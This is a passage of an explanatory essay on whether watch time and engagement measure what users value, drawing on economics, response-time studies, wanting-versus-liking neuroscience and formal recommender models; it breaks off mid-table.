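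The log can't show these margins. A rational viewer stops a video at about the point where another minute would be worth less than the alternative, whether they loved the earlier minutes or barely tolerated them. So the stopping point shows how long the video was worth more than 10 cents a minute, but not how much more. Ranking items by minutes measures net gain only if they all beat the alternative by about the same margin per minute. That might be roughly true of two comedy sketches by the same group, but it is much less likely for a guitar lesson and a set of crash clips, and large platforms routinely rank such different items against each other.

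Judging how much people care about content by the time they spend on it is like judging what they value by how much money they spend on it. Most households spend far more on restaurants than on tap water, but would give up restaurants first.

### When time is a cost of getting something else

Becker's theory also explains why less time can be better. In his model, households combine goods with their own time to produce what they want, such as having seen a play or having slept well. Time is an input, so getting the same result in less time is better, and the amount spent doesn't show how good the result is.

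The viewer with the dripping tap wants it to stop dripping. Suppose a repair is worth $40 to them because it saves calling a plumber, and their time is worth 10 cents a minute. If a guide works, the net gain is $40 minus 10 cents for each minute of watching. A six-minute guide that works is worth $39.40, and a two-minute guide that works equally well is worth $39.80. A fifteen-minute guide that leaves the tap dripping is worth minus $1.50. If the viewer watches all three to the end, ranking by watch time puts the useless guide first and the best one last.

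A defender of watch time could reply that a good short guide will bring people back, so that total minutes eventually rise. This can happen, but if guides take two minutes instead of six, people have to watch more than three times as many before total watch time goes up. They might conceivably watch that many more comedy sketches, but not that many more guides to fixing a tap, since they repair taps only when they drip. The viewer might trust YouTube more and use it for other things, but the platform would then need to connect those later visits to the guide, which is difficult for the same reasons that it can't connect a user's loyalty next year to one post this evening.

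Whether a short or long visit is a good sign depends on what the person came for, which can differ even for the same content. Someone in the middle of cooking can use a video for instructions, where a short visit is good, while someone else watches the same video for entertainment, where a long one is. A search for "how to fix a dripping tap" makes the person's purpose quite clear, but a click on the home page usually doesn't.

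### Why a quick decision signals a strong preference

Psychologists and economists also use time to measure how strongly people prefer things, but in their experiments, shorter decision times indicate stronger preferences. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who each choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. Both choose to wait for the $40, so their choices alone don't show who is more patient. But Anne takes 5 seconds to decide and Bob takes 10. Anne is probably more patient, since she seems to have found the decision easier.

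A common explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence for one option over the other. The total starts at zero and wanders up or down until it reaches a threshold, b, on one side or the other, at which point the person chooses. It drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, which increases with the difference in value between the options. In the simplest version, with the noise scaled to 1, the average time to a decision is

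(b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With b = 1, a large difference in value (v = 3) gives an average time of 0.33 and a 99.8 per cent chance of choosing the better option. A smaller difference (v = 1) gives 0.76 and 88 per cent. When the options are worth exactly the same, the average time is 1 and the choice is a coin toss.

Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether they could infer people's preferences from their response times. In one experiment, 61 people first had to decide whether to take a gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who took longer tended to mind losses less, as measured over 30 such decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A single response time therefore provided some of the information that otherwise took 30 choices to get. In another version, people saw each gamble twice.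 The choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, against 1.4 seconds for those they repeated, as one would expect if slow choices are between options that people value almost equally.

The same approach seems to work without looking at the choices. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* estimated how steeply people discount later rewards, first from what they chose and then only from how long they took to choose, and got nearly identical rates.

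Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed in *Time Will Tell* that response times can also fill a gap in the ordinary theory of revealed preference. People are inconsistent, so economists usually assume that someone who chooses x over y more than half the time prefers x on average. This can be wrong. Suppose a person likes x more by 1 unit on 60 per cent of occasions, and likes y more by 5 units on the other 40 per cent. They mostly choose x, but on average they prefer y by 1.4 units.

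Response times can rule this out, because a strong preference for y should produce quick choices of y. If p is the probability of choosing x, and Fx(t) and Fy(t) are the proportions of x choices and y choices made within t seconds, then choosing x more than half the time reveals a preference for x provided that

Fy(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × Fx(t)

for every t. With p = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5. If the person makes 20 per cent of their x choices within the first second, they can make at most 30 per cent of their y choices in that time. The result doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the randomness in people's preferences, only that larger differences in value lead to faster decisions.

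The two literatures don't contradict each other, because they time different things. The experiments measure the time from when the options appear to when the person chooses. Anne gets her $40 whether she takes 5 seconds or 50, and she gets nothing from the time itself. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues observe that it would seem strange for people to spend the most time on decisions where the least is at stake, and explain that it takes longer to tell two close values apart. Watch time is measured after the choice, and the viewing is what the person gets. A fan who picks the Wimbledon highlights in half a second and then watches for twenty minutes gives evidence of a strong preference by both measures.

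The direction reverses again when people look at something and turn it down. Konovalov and Krajbich describe an online shopper who inspects several products and buys none, but lingers over some that are probably the most appealing. In the same model, a slow rejection means that the person only weakly preferred rejecting the item. Likewise, a quick swipe past a video indicates a strong preference for something else.

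| What the clock measures | What a longer time suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from seeing the options to picking one | The item only just beat the others | The options were hard to understand |
| Time spent on an item before turning it down | The item came close to being picked | The person was reading it, or confused by it |
| Time spent on an item after picking it | The item kept beating other uses of the time | Nobody was watching, or the useful part came late |

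Time spent deciding and time spent viewing are fairly easy to separate on a page of thumbnails, but hard to separate in a feed. When someone stops on a post for four seconds and scrolls on, they may have come close to opening it, or they may have read the whole thing and enjoyed it. Dwell time is four seconds in both cases, so a platform can't simply apply the laboratory result, or its reverse, to dwell time.

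Most of the decisions Konovalov and Krajbich studied in the laboratory took one to three seconds, and they warn that their findings may not apply to slower, more complicated ones. People also take longer when the stakes are higher or the problem is more complex, so some long response times may come from careful thought instead of indifference. Someone choosing a film for their family is probably slowed by the stakes, the complexity of the choice and indifference between some of the options.

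### Comparing minutes from different people

Response times differ between people for reasons unrelated to preference. Bob may be slower than Anne because he is older, or because he reads everything twice. Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements have run into this problem and have mostly avoided comparing people. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes adding decision times to the usual record of which of two options a person preferred. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, also use response times, but rank each one only against others from a similar source, such as the same person. In their simulations, where some groups of responses were artificially slower than others, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as one that ignored response times to perform equally well. The response times were simulated too, so the test shows how to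 use the signal if it exists, but not how strong it is in real people.

The same problem is worse for watch time, because people differ widely in how much free time they have. Suppose a nurse has 30 free minutes in the evening and a student has 300, so that a free minute is worth $1 to the nurse and 5 cents to the student. The nurse watches videos for 20 minutes and the student watches for 200.

| Measure | Nurse | Student | Who seems to care more |
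|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 20 | 200 | The student, by ten to one |
| Share of free time | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | Neither |
| Value of the time given up | $20 | $10 | The nurse, by two to one |

If time spent shows how much people care because they give something up to spend it, we should look at what each person gave up. The nurse gave up twice as much, so this argument supports the bottom row and implies that we shouldn't count all minutes equally.

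But the bottom row measures everything in dollars. If an extra dollar matters twice as much to the student as it does to the nurse, then the student's $10 is as great a sacrifice as the nurse's $20, and they are equal again. Valuing time by what people could earn also tends to give well-paid people more influence, and it seems odd to say that a lawyer cares more about a cat video than a cleaner does because the lawyer earns more per hour. Economists have long argued about whether such comparisons between people can be made at all. A platform that adds up minutes makes such a comparison by giving everyone's minutes the same value.

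The same difficulty arises when one person's circumstances change. Suppose a raise and the chance of paid overtime increase the value of the nurse's free time to $1.50 a minute, and the nurse cuts back from 20 minutes of video to 15. Becker's theory predicts this shift away from time-consuming activities, at least when the raise doesn't also make the nurse richer overall. A platform that measures interest by time spent would record a 25 per cent fall. But the nurse may like the videos exactly as much as before, and is now giving up $22.50 worth of time to watch them instead of $20.

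### How heavy users gain weight

Differences between people matter when a platform combines their data, which it does when it trains a shared model, decides whether to keep a change to the system, or pays creators for total views or hours. They wouldn't matter if the platform used the nurse's minutes only to rank videos for the nurse, because multiplying all of one person's watch times by ten doesn't change which video comes first.

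Suppose YouTube tests a change that raises the student's viewing from 200 minutes to 212 and cuts the nurse's from 20 to 12. Total watch time rises by 4 minutes, so the change looks like an improvement. But the student watches 6 per cent more and the nurse 40 per cent less. If the platform averaged these percentages, it would see a fall of 17 per cent and reject the change. A platform with millions of users that maximises total minutes will keep choosing changes that suit people who have a lot of time to watch, even if nobody at the company wants to favour them.

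A small group of heavy users can dominate what a model learns in the same way, since they produce more examples as well as longer ones. To prevent this, Covington and colleagues at YouTube drew a fixed number of training examples from each user.

A stronger correction compares each person's behaviour with their own average, much as Yahoo compared visits with others on the same device. If the nurse spends 15 of 20 minutes on comedy and the student spends 150 of 200, both spend three-quarters of their viewing time on it. This removes the effect of free time, and also of habits such as leaving videos running in the background, provided the person does it with all kinds of content. It doesn't remove the effects of watching on different evenings or in different places, such as on the train or on the sofa.

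Some people watch more because they care more about videos, and normalisation also makes them look the same as people who care little. Someone who opens the app once a month and watches three minutes of gardening videos has a gardening share of 100 per cent. It can make sense to give heavy users more weight. A bus company would reasonably give more weight to a daily commuter than to someone who took one bus last year, because the commuter has more at stake. The case for equal weights is strongest when differences in use come mainly from how much spare time people have, and a platform usually doesn't know whether they do.

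Some evidence suggests that heavy users want different things from everyone else. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 per cent to 26 per cent. But among the heaviest social media users, 44 per cent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent prefer chronological ones.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of weights could matter. Suppose the heaviest users are 28 per cent of the public, YouGov's figure for American social media users, and each spends four times as long on social media as everyone else, a multiple invented for this example. They would then account for 61 per cent of the hours. To match the published totals, the rest of the public would have to prefer chronological feeds by about 49 per cent to 19. Weighting each person's answer by their hours would shrink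 the 20-point lead for chronological feeds to 8 points. A larger difference in hours would shrink it further.

The reason heavy users lean this way is less clear. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the YouGov findings from 30 August, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. People who already liked algorithmic feeds may instead use social media more because it suits them, in which case their hours are a reasonable sign of preference. The poll covers only one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Age probably explains part of the pattern too, since heavy users tend to be younger. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 per cent to 30, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 per cent to 16.

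People can prefer an algorithmic feed and still want to spend less time on it. YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* reports that 46 per cent of British social media users want to cut down, rising to 67 per cent among those who use it for three hours or more on a typical day. The British and American results are therefore compatible. But if hours measured how much people value social media, we would expect the heaviest users to be the least likely to want to cut down.

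## Wanting something and liking it

Neuroscience offers one explanation for why heavy users keep going back to social media they want to use less. The brain process that draws a person towards a reward is partly separate from the process that makes the reward pleasant, so someone could feel strongly drawn to a feed they don't much enjoy. The evidence for this separation is very good in rats but weaker for people on their phones, and some of the most careful recent work suggests the opposite.

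### Two kinds of wanting, and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have developed the distinction between wanting and liking since the late 1980s. They use "wanting" to mean the pull of a reward, which a cue such as the smell of coffee or the buzz of a phone often sets off. They also call it incentive salience, because the cue both grabs attention and is attractive. Liking is the pleasure the reward gives when it arrives, also called its hedonic impact. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts both words in quotation marks because he means processes that can happen without the person's awareness.

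When Berridge writes wanting without quotation marks, he means it in the everyday sense of a conscious desire for some goal. This might be called a considered desire, and people can have one without feeling any pull, as most do about filing a tax return. Usually the pull makes a considered desire feel more urgent, so people rarely notice that the two are separate. They notice when the two conflict, as when a smoker who sincerely wants to quit smells somebody else's cigarette and feels drawn to smoke.

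Wanting depends mainly on the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of neurons that run from the midbrain to areas including the nucleus accumbens and release dopamine there. Liking depends more on the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals, which act in small areas called hotspots, according to *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026). One hotspot is also in the nucleus accumbens, so activity there doesn't by itself show whether a person wants something or likes it.

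Berridge and Aldridge (2008) connect this to economics through four kinds of utility that Daniel Kahneman and others had distinguished: how good people predict something will be, how strongly they choose it (decision utility), how good it is while they have it, and how good they remember it being. Wanting is a form of decision utility. A log of clicks and minutes records decisions, so anyone who uses it to measure the other three kinds has to assume that all four roughly match.

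### Rats that would not eat but still enjoyed sugar

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and others tested this by using rats' facial reactions to score how much they liked a taste. Rats, like human babies, apes and monkeys, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste they had previously liked, so the licking wasn't just a fixed reflex. It seems the rats still liked sugar but no longer wanted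 it.

If dopamine drives wanting and not liking, extra dopamine should increase wanting without increasing liking. A team at Michigan tested this by comparing 12 mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels by about 70 per cent with 12 ordinary mice. Each mouse had to run down an alley to reach a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. While learning the task, the mutants paused about once per run, compared with 15 times for the ordinary mice, and turned back a fifth as often. They ran no faster, so the mutation had not simply made them better runners. But the mutants showed no more signs of pleasure than the ordinary mice when given sugar water at three strengths.

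Raised dopamine could have helped the mutants learn instead of making them want the cereal more. Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, used a design that makes this less likely. They taught rats to press one of two levers for sugar pellets and, separately, that a 30-second light meant free pellets. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, or a plain fluid into the nucleus accumbens and let the rats press the levers. The light made the rats press more, and amphetamine strengthened this effect. Neither a better taste nor learning from new rewards can explain the extra pressing, because the rats received no sugar during the test. Amphetamine also did not increase their pleasure reactions to sugar.

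A third kind of experiment shows how quickly wanting can change. Rats learned that a cue predicted an intensely salty solution, which they disliked, and they began to avoid the cue. The researchers then deprived them of sodium. The next time the cue appeared, the rats approached it, although they had always disliked the solution. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, this switch happens even in animals that have never been short of salt before and so could not have learned that it would now taste good.

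The salt experiment separates wanting from the memory of past rewards. It isn't a clean example of wanting without liking, though it is sometimes described as one. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) acknowledges that a sodium shortage raises both, since salt-starved rats do enjoy salt. The experiment points to a different problem for recommender systems, because a model trained only on what someone watched when rested and cheerful has to extrapolate to what they will want when tired.

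Some researchers interpret the dopamine experiments differently. *Putting desire on a budget* argues that dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a reward. It cites work by Salamone and others in which changing dopamine did not change which foods animals preferred when they could get the food without effort. If that is right, the experiments may apply less to feeds, where getting the next video takes one flick of the thumb, than to activities that take real work.

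### Evidence from people

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, but patients still rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes normally, even when they have become apathetic about getting them. Some drugs for the disease directly stimulate dopamine receptors, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, including compulsive gambling, shopping and internet use. Some patients also take far more of their dopamine medication than prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it any more than other patients do.

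In one study, cocaine users pressed a button for a very low dose of cocaine more often than a button for salt water, but they said that both buttons delivered nothing and that they were pressing them about equally. The dose influenced what they did even though it was too small for them to feel.

Something similar can happen in people who don't use drugs. In an experiment Berridge describes, researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at thirsty volunteers too briefly for them to notice. Volunteers shown happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered to pay more for it, than those shown neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The volunteers' mood ratings did not change, so people can't always report what is influencing them. But mood ratings are a poor guide to how much anyone enjoyed the drink.

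These human studies are harder to interpret than the work on rats, because the patients were ill and the cocaine users were on drugs. When researchers ask healthy people how much they want something, the answers tend to reflect how much they expect to like it as well. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats cases where wanting and liking separate as exceptions, often caused by illness or artificial interference with dopamine, and argues that wanting normally works by influencing how much value a reward has. Berridge himself says that the two usually occur together in human life. A claim that they have separated for ordinary users of an app therefore needs evidence about those users.

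### How wanting can outgrow liking

According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory of addiction, repeated use of a drug, especially in bursts, can make a susceptible person's dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and its cues. The change can last for years after the person stops using the drug. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, the person comes to want the drug more without enjoying it more.

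The theory doesn't require pleasure to fade, though people often assume it does, and Robinson and Berridge partly blame a graph in their 1993 paper for the confusion. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In an extreme case, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats encountered a rod that gave them electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though nothing suggests that they enjoyed the shocks.

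An app's log of opens can misrepresent how much someone likes using it. Suppose someone opens an app 10 times a day in January and 30 times a day in June, and enjoys each visit exactly as much as before. Measured by opens, their interest has tripled, and a system trained on opens would treat the increase as a large improvement in how well it served them.

People scrolling a feed don't know whether the next post will be any good, and this kind of uncertainty strengthens wanting in animals. Rats find a cue that predicts food half the time more attractive than one that predicts it every time. But this similarity to a cause of sensitisation isn't evidence that feeds have sensitised the people who use them. Even addictive drugs don't cause addiction in most people who take them. Among those who try heroin, 25 to 40 per cent become addicted.

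Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction. They now think that some people may become sensitised to an activity without taking drugs, and cite brain-imaging studies of compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive pornography use. The evidence on social media comes from other studies and is mixed.

### Measuring both for social media

In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) asked 240 young adults, mostly students at Durham University, how far they agreed with four statements about urges to use social media and four about enjoying it. They also asked participants how long they spent on it, how often they checked it, and whether it caused problems such as neglected work.

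Wanting and liking were only weakly correlated (0.22). The researchers then calculated how much of the difference between people each could explain, entering liking first so that anything both could explain was attributed to liking. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, repeated the analysis with new participants and found a rather different result for time spent.

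| What the researchers tried to explain | Explained by liking | Added by wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic use (2021) | 0.1 per cent | 43.4 per cent |
| Frequency of checking (2021) | 0.9 per cent | 32.5 per cent |
| Daily time spent (2021) | 1.8 per cent | 10.9 per cent |
| Daily time spent (2022) | 5.3 per cent | 2.1 per cent |

The first two rows support the theory less strongly than they appear to, because the statements about wanting overlap with the measures of checking and problematic use. All four mention an urge or a need to check, for instance on waking or before bed, and people who often feel an urge to check can be expected to check often. The scale for problematic use also includes statements about urges to use social media more and about feeling restless after not checking. The liking statements are much broader, and one of them is about whether social media makes the person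 feel better about themselves, which is closer to an overall verdict than to momentary pleasure.

Time spent is the outcome most relevant to watch time and dwell time, and it overlaps least with the questions. In the later study it was more closely related to liking than to wanting, but together the two explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in it. Wadsley and Ihssen also showed people the logos of social media sites and asked how much each made them want to check. Those who reacted more strongly tended to report more wanting and more checking, but they did not like social media noticeably more or spend more time on it. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, likewise found that time spent and frequency of checking were linked to different motives. So it may be a mistake to treat all engagement as one thing. How often someone opens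 an app is probably a better sign of wanting, while how long they stay has at least something to do with liking.

These comparisons are between people, however, so differences in free time can hide a link between liking and time spent. A ranking model mostly needs to compare items for one person, and someone with little time for social media may still spend it on the posts she likes best.

Gunschera and colleagues measured wanting through effort instead of asking people about their urges. In their first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 repeatedly chose whether to make an effort, adjusted to their own ability, in return for time on TikTok or Netflix. From these choices the researchers estimated each person's general readiness to work for the reward, regardless of its size or the effort required, as their measure of wanting. If TikTok's design amplifies wanting, people should have been readier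 to work for TikTok than for Netflix, but any difference was small and uncertain. The gap between wanting and liking was still bigger for TikTok, because people liked it less than Netflix.

The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. Wanting was similar in the two groups, and so was the gap between wanting and liking. The people who felt addicted liked TikTok more than the others did, which doesn't fit the idea that they use it compulsively without enjoying it. None of the laboratory measures in either experiment was related to scores on the most widely used questionnaire about social media addiction.

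In half of the second experiment, people worked for a version of TikTok without colour or sound. Ratings of liking fell by nearly one standard deviation, but wanting did not fall at all. People may have been working for something they no longer enjoyed, though this happened in both groups, including among people who did not feel addicted. The measure might also be too blunt to detect the difference between normal TikTok and a grey, silent version, in which case it may not be able to detect a moderate increase in wanting either. Gunschera and colleagues point out that they did not test reactions to cues, such as notifications, where incentive sensitisation should be easiest to find.

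Even so, this is the most direct test so far, and its results went against nearly every prediction of the addiction account. The researchers worry that treatments borrowed from drug addiction, such as complete abstinence, may target the wrong mechanism, but they don't conclude that people who feel unable to control their use are imagining it. Critics have also long warned that questionnaires adapted from drug addiction can make a normal habit look like a disease.

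### Forecasting views from brain scans

In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) studied individual videos, which is closer to what a recommender system does. They scanned the brains of 36 people who first chose from YouTube thumbnails and then watched 32 of the videos. Participants could stop each video after the first four to eight seconds. They then rated how engaging it was, how positive or negative they felt, and how aroused they were.

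People watched more of a video when it made them feel positive and excited, and their ratings accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in how much they watched. This is decent evidence that watch time follows liking when people are paying attention and can easily stop. The evidence is weaker because they gave the ratings after deciding whether to stop, and someone who has just abandoned a video is unlikely to rate it as exciting.

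The researchers then tried to forecast how many views per day the same videos had received on YouTube. The volunteers' brain activity in the first four seconds of a video forecast this, but their choices of thumbnails and their ratings did not. Videos got more views if they produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens and less in the anterior insula, an area the researchers link with negative or general arousal. The model based on brain activity explained 28 per cent of the variation in views.

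Brain responses were the only measure that mattered for forecasting the number of views, though Stanford News (2020) reported this as true of popularity in general. The volunteers' own viewing explained 35 per cent of the variation in the share of a video that YouTube's viewers watched, while brain activity explained 16 per cent. Together with the ratings, they explained 51 per cent.

The study shows that what attracts a crowd to a video can differ from what a sample of viewers say about it afterwards. One possible explanation is that the scans detected wanting, which drives views, while the ratings detected liking, which doesn't. The timing fits this explanation, because activity averaged over the whole video did not improve the forecasts. But the scanner measured blood flow, not dopamine, and the nucleus accumbens is involved in both wanting and liking. Tong and colleagues describe the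 activity as a sign of positive excitement, which includes some of each. They suggest that people's first emotional reactions are more alike than their final decisions, so the brain activity of a few dozen people can represent that of millions of viewers. The percentages are rough because the study used only 32 videos.

### From a log entry to a state of mind

Clicking on a thumbnail resembles the lever pressing in Wyvell and Berridge's experiment, because a cue signals a reward and the person acts before getting it. Scrolling is similar, since people flick past one post in the hope of a better one. Watching is harder to classify. Four minutes into a video, viewers are already getting whatever pleasure it gives, so they may be staying for that, for what they expect next, or because they haven't thought about stopping.

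Usage logs don't record whether people want something or like it. Someone who opens an app forty times a day and leaves within seconds may feel a strong pull and get little pleasure, or may be waiting for news from a hospital. Someone who locks their phone in a drawer because the pull is so strong generates no usage data while it is there.

Wanting can influence what people click on even if they aren't addicted, because it is part of every ordinary reward. But if most users aren't sensitised, their wanting and liking should mostly agree, so what they click on and watch is a fair, if noisy, guide to what they enjoy. Critics of the addiction analogy are therefore partly defending watch time. The defence is only partial because liking is about pleasure, and people also judge whether something was worth having. This reflective value can differ from both wanting and liking.

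| | Wanting | Liking | Reflective value | What the log probably shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping thread that the reader hates | High | Low | Usually low | Long dwell time, perhaps several replies |
| A demanding lecture that the viewer is glad to have watched | Low | Low or moderate | High | Pauses and a late finish, or none |
| A pleasant video that the viewer regrets | High | High | Low | Watched to the end |

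A teacher finds a thread in which strangers argue that teachers are lazy, and she reads two hundred replies with her jaw clenched. Wanting without liking describes this well, and she may later wish she had never opened the thread. But if the people arguing are parents at her own school, she may be glad to know what they think, even though reading it was unpleasant. Her dwell time and her lack of enjoyment would be the same in both cases, so even an accurate measure of pleasure would not distinguish the reading she regrets from the reading she is glad she did.

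The lecture has the opposite problem. Someone who has meant for weeks to learn about Roman concrete may have a considered desire to watch an hour on it, yet feel no urge to start it at ten at night and find the middle third difficult. They may still count it as the best hour of their week's viewing. A system that ranks by clicks will rarely offer it, and one that ranks by enjoyment while watching might not offer it much more often. Platforms get some evidence of considered desire when people search for a lecture or save it for later, but people may also save a lecture instead of watching it.

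People can regret watching a video that they both wanted to watch and enjoyed. Suppose a student watches forty minutes of sketches at one in the morning, laughs throughout, and regrets it during her exam at nine. Dopamine doesn't explain her regret, because she wanted the sketches and enjoyed them as much as she expected to. She regrets the lost sleep, and might still recommend the sketches to a friend. Economists often describe this as a conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective one.

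The student's judgment at nine shouldn't necessarily override her judgment at one in the morning. She is tired and worried, she only dimly remembers laughing, and she may be blaming the sketches for an exam she would have found hard anyway. If she had passed easily, she might have called the same forty minutes a well-earned break. Reflective value is therefore also hard to measure, and people's answers can depend on when somebody asks.

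## A model in which longer sessions bring less value

If a student has one self that keeps watching at one in the morning and another that regrets it at nine, the length of her session depends on both, but a platform sees only the total. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a simple model of this conflict. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest who ate them was hoping the host would take the bowl away. The host means well, and so does the platform in their model. It wants users to be happy, and any harm comes from misreading what they do. (The acknowledgements thank Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's change to watch time, for his feedback.)

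### Two selves and one feed

A user looks at a feed one item at a time. While the user's reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the span of the content. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.

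The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, called the content's moreishness, the item appeals to the impulsive self enough that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to go on.

As long as the reflective self is interested, both selves are content to stay, so p makes no difference. The user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The average number of items in this part of the session is therefore

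1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user sees one more item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds p / (1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives the average session length, E[T], and the average utility to the reflective self, E[S]:

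E[T] = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If E[S] would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

### Twenty items, worth 20 or nothing

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1, and a platform starts with a feed that has no moreishness. It then tries two changes.

| Feed | q | p | Average items per session | Average utility |
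|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Longer span | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes double the average session length. The longer span also doubles the user's gain, but the added moreishness wipes it out, because the user spends ten items' worth of time wishing to be elsewhere.

An analyst who had every session length, and not just the average, could tell these two feeds apart. On the feed with the longer span, one session in 20 ends after a single item, compared with fewer than one in 100 on the moreish feed. Session lengths can't always distinguish feeds, though, because p and q affect them in exactly the same way. Suppose v is 6. A feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 has a utility of 49, and a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 has a utility of 1. Session lengths on the two feeds have the same distribution, with an average of 11 items,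 so no amount of data on session length could tell the feeds apart.

### Rising engagement, then nothing

Suppose again that v = 2 and q = 0.9, and that the platform raises moreishness in small steps. At p = 0.5 the average session is 11 items and the utility is 9. At p = 0.8 the session has grown to 14 items and the utility has fallen to 6, and at p = 0.9 they are 19 and 1. Judged by session length, each step looks like an improvement. Just past p = 10/11 the utility becomes negative, the user goes "cold turkey", and the average session falls from 20 items to none.

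Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only moreishness changes. Sessions get longer as p rises until the user stops coming, so they are longest just before that point. A platform that maximizes session length therefore reduces the user's utility to zero.

Whatever makes content moreish may also make it better. Suppose each item's value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. As p increases, utility climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, at p = 0.68 and a session of 12 items. It then falls, reaching zero when sessions average 29.5 items. Some appeal to impulse is good for this user, so minimising moreishness would leave them worse off.

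### When engagement is a good guide

Longer sessions can bring less value even if nobody acts on impulse. Suppose the platform replaces the original feed with one whose items are worth 1.3 each but hold the user's interest for longer, with q = 0.95 and p = 0. Sessions double to 20 items, and utility falls from 10 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos that serves the same purpose as one short video.

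They prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item. If it isn't more moreish, its longer sessions must come from a longer span. Its items must then be worth less, because otherwise the feed would be at least as good for the user as the best one.

It follows that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all content is worth about the same. If p is never above a, and v is always within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

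2b × E[T] + a(v₀ + b) / (1 − a)

where E[T] is the session length on the best feed. With a and b both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of 10 items, the loss is at most 1.1, out of a utility of about 10. If b is 0.2 instead, the limit rises to 4.1. Small differences in value matter a lot because the user loses a little on every item. A service that ranks guitar lessons against car-crash clips doesn't meet the second condition.

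Nothing in the model implies that a platform is more likely to increase moreishness than quality, but *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a reason to expect this. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across users than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them more easily. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits with how little time users have for each decision in a feed.

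### A loss with no impulsive self

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show that a platform can lose much of the available utility even when every user chooses sensibly. In their model, most users prefer popular content and a minority would get far more from niche content. The platform doesn't know at first which group a user belongs to. On each visit, a user picks the best item on offer or does something else.

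This example uses invented numbers to show how the loss arises. Of 100 users, 10 are niche fans, and each user visits 50 times. A popular item is worth 2 to anyone who picks it, and a niche item is worth 10 to a fan and nothing to others. If the platform shows two popular items, users pick one on 90 per cent of visits. If it shows one popular and one niche item, fans pick the niche item on 92 per cent of visits, and other users pick the popular item on 85 per cent because they have less to choose from.

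| What the platform shows | Items picked in 5,000 visits | Total value |
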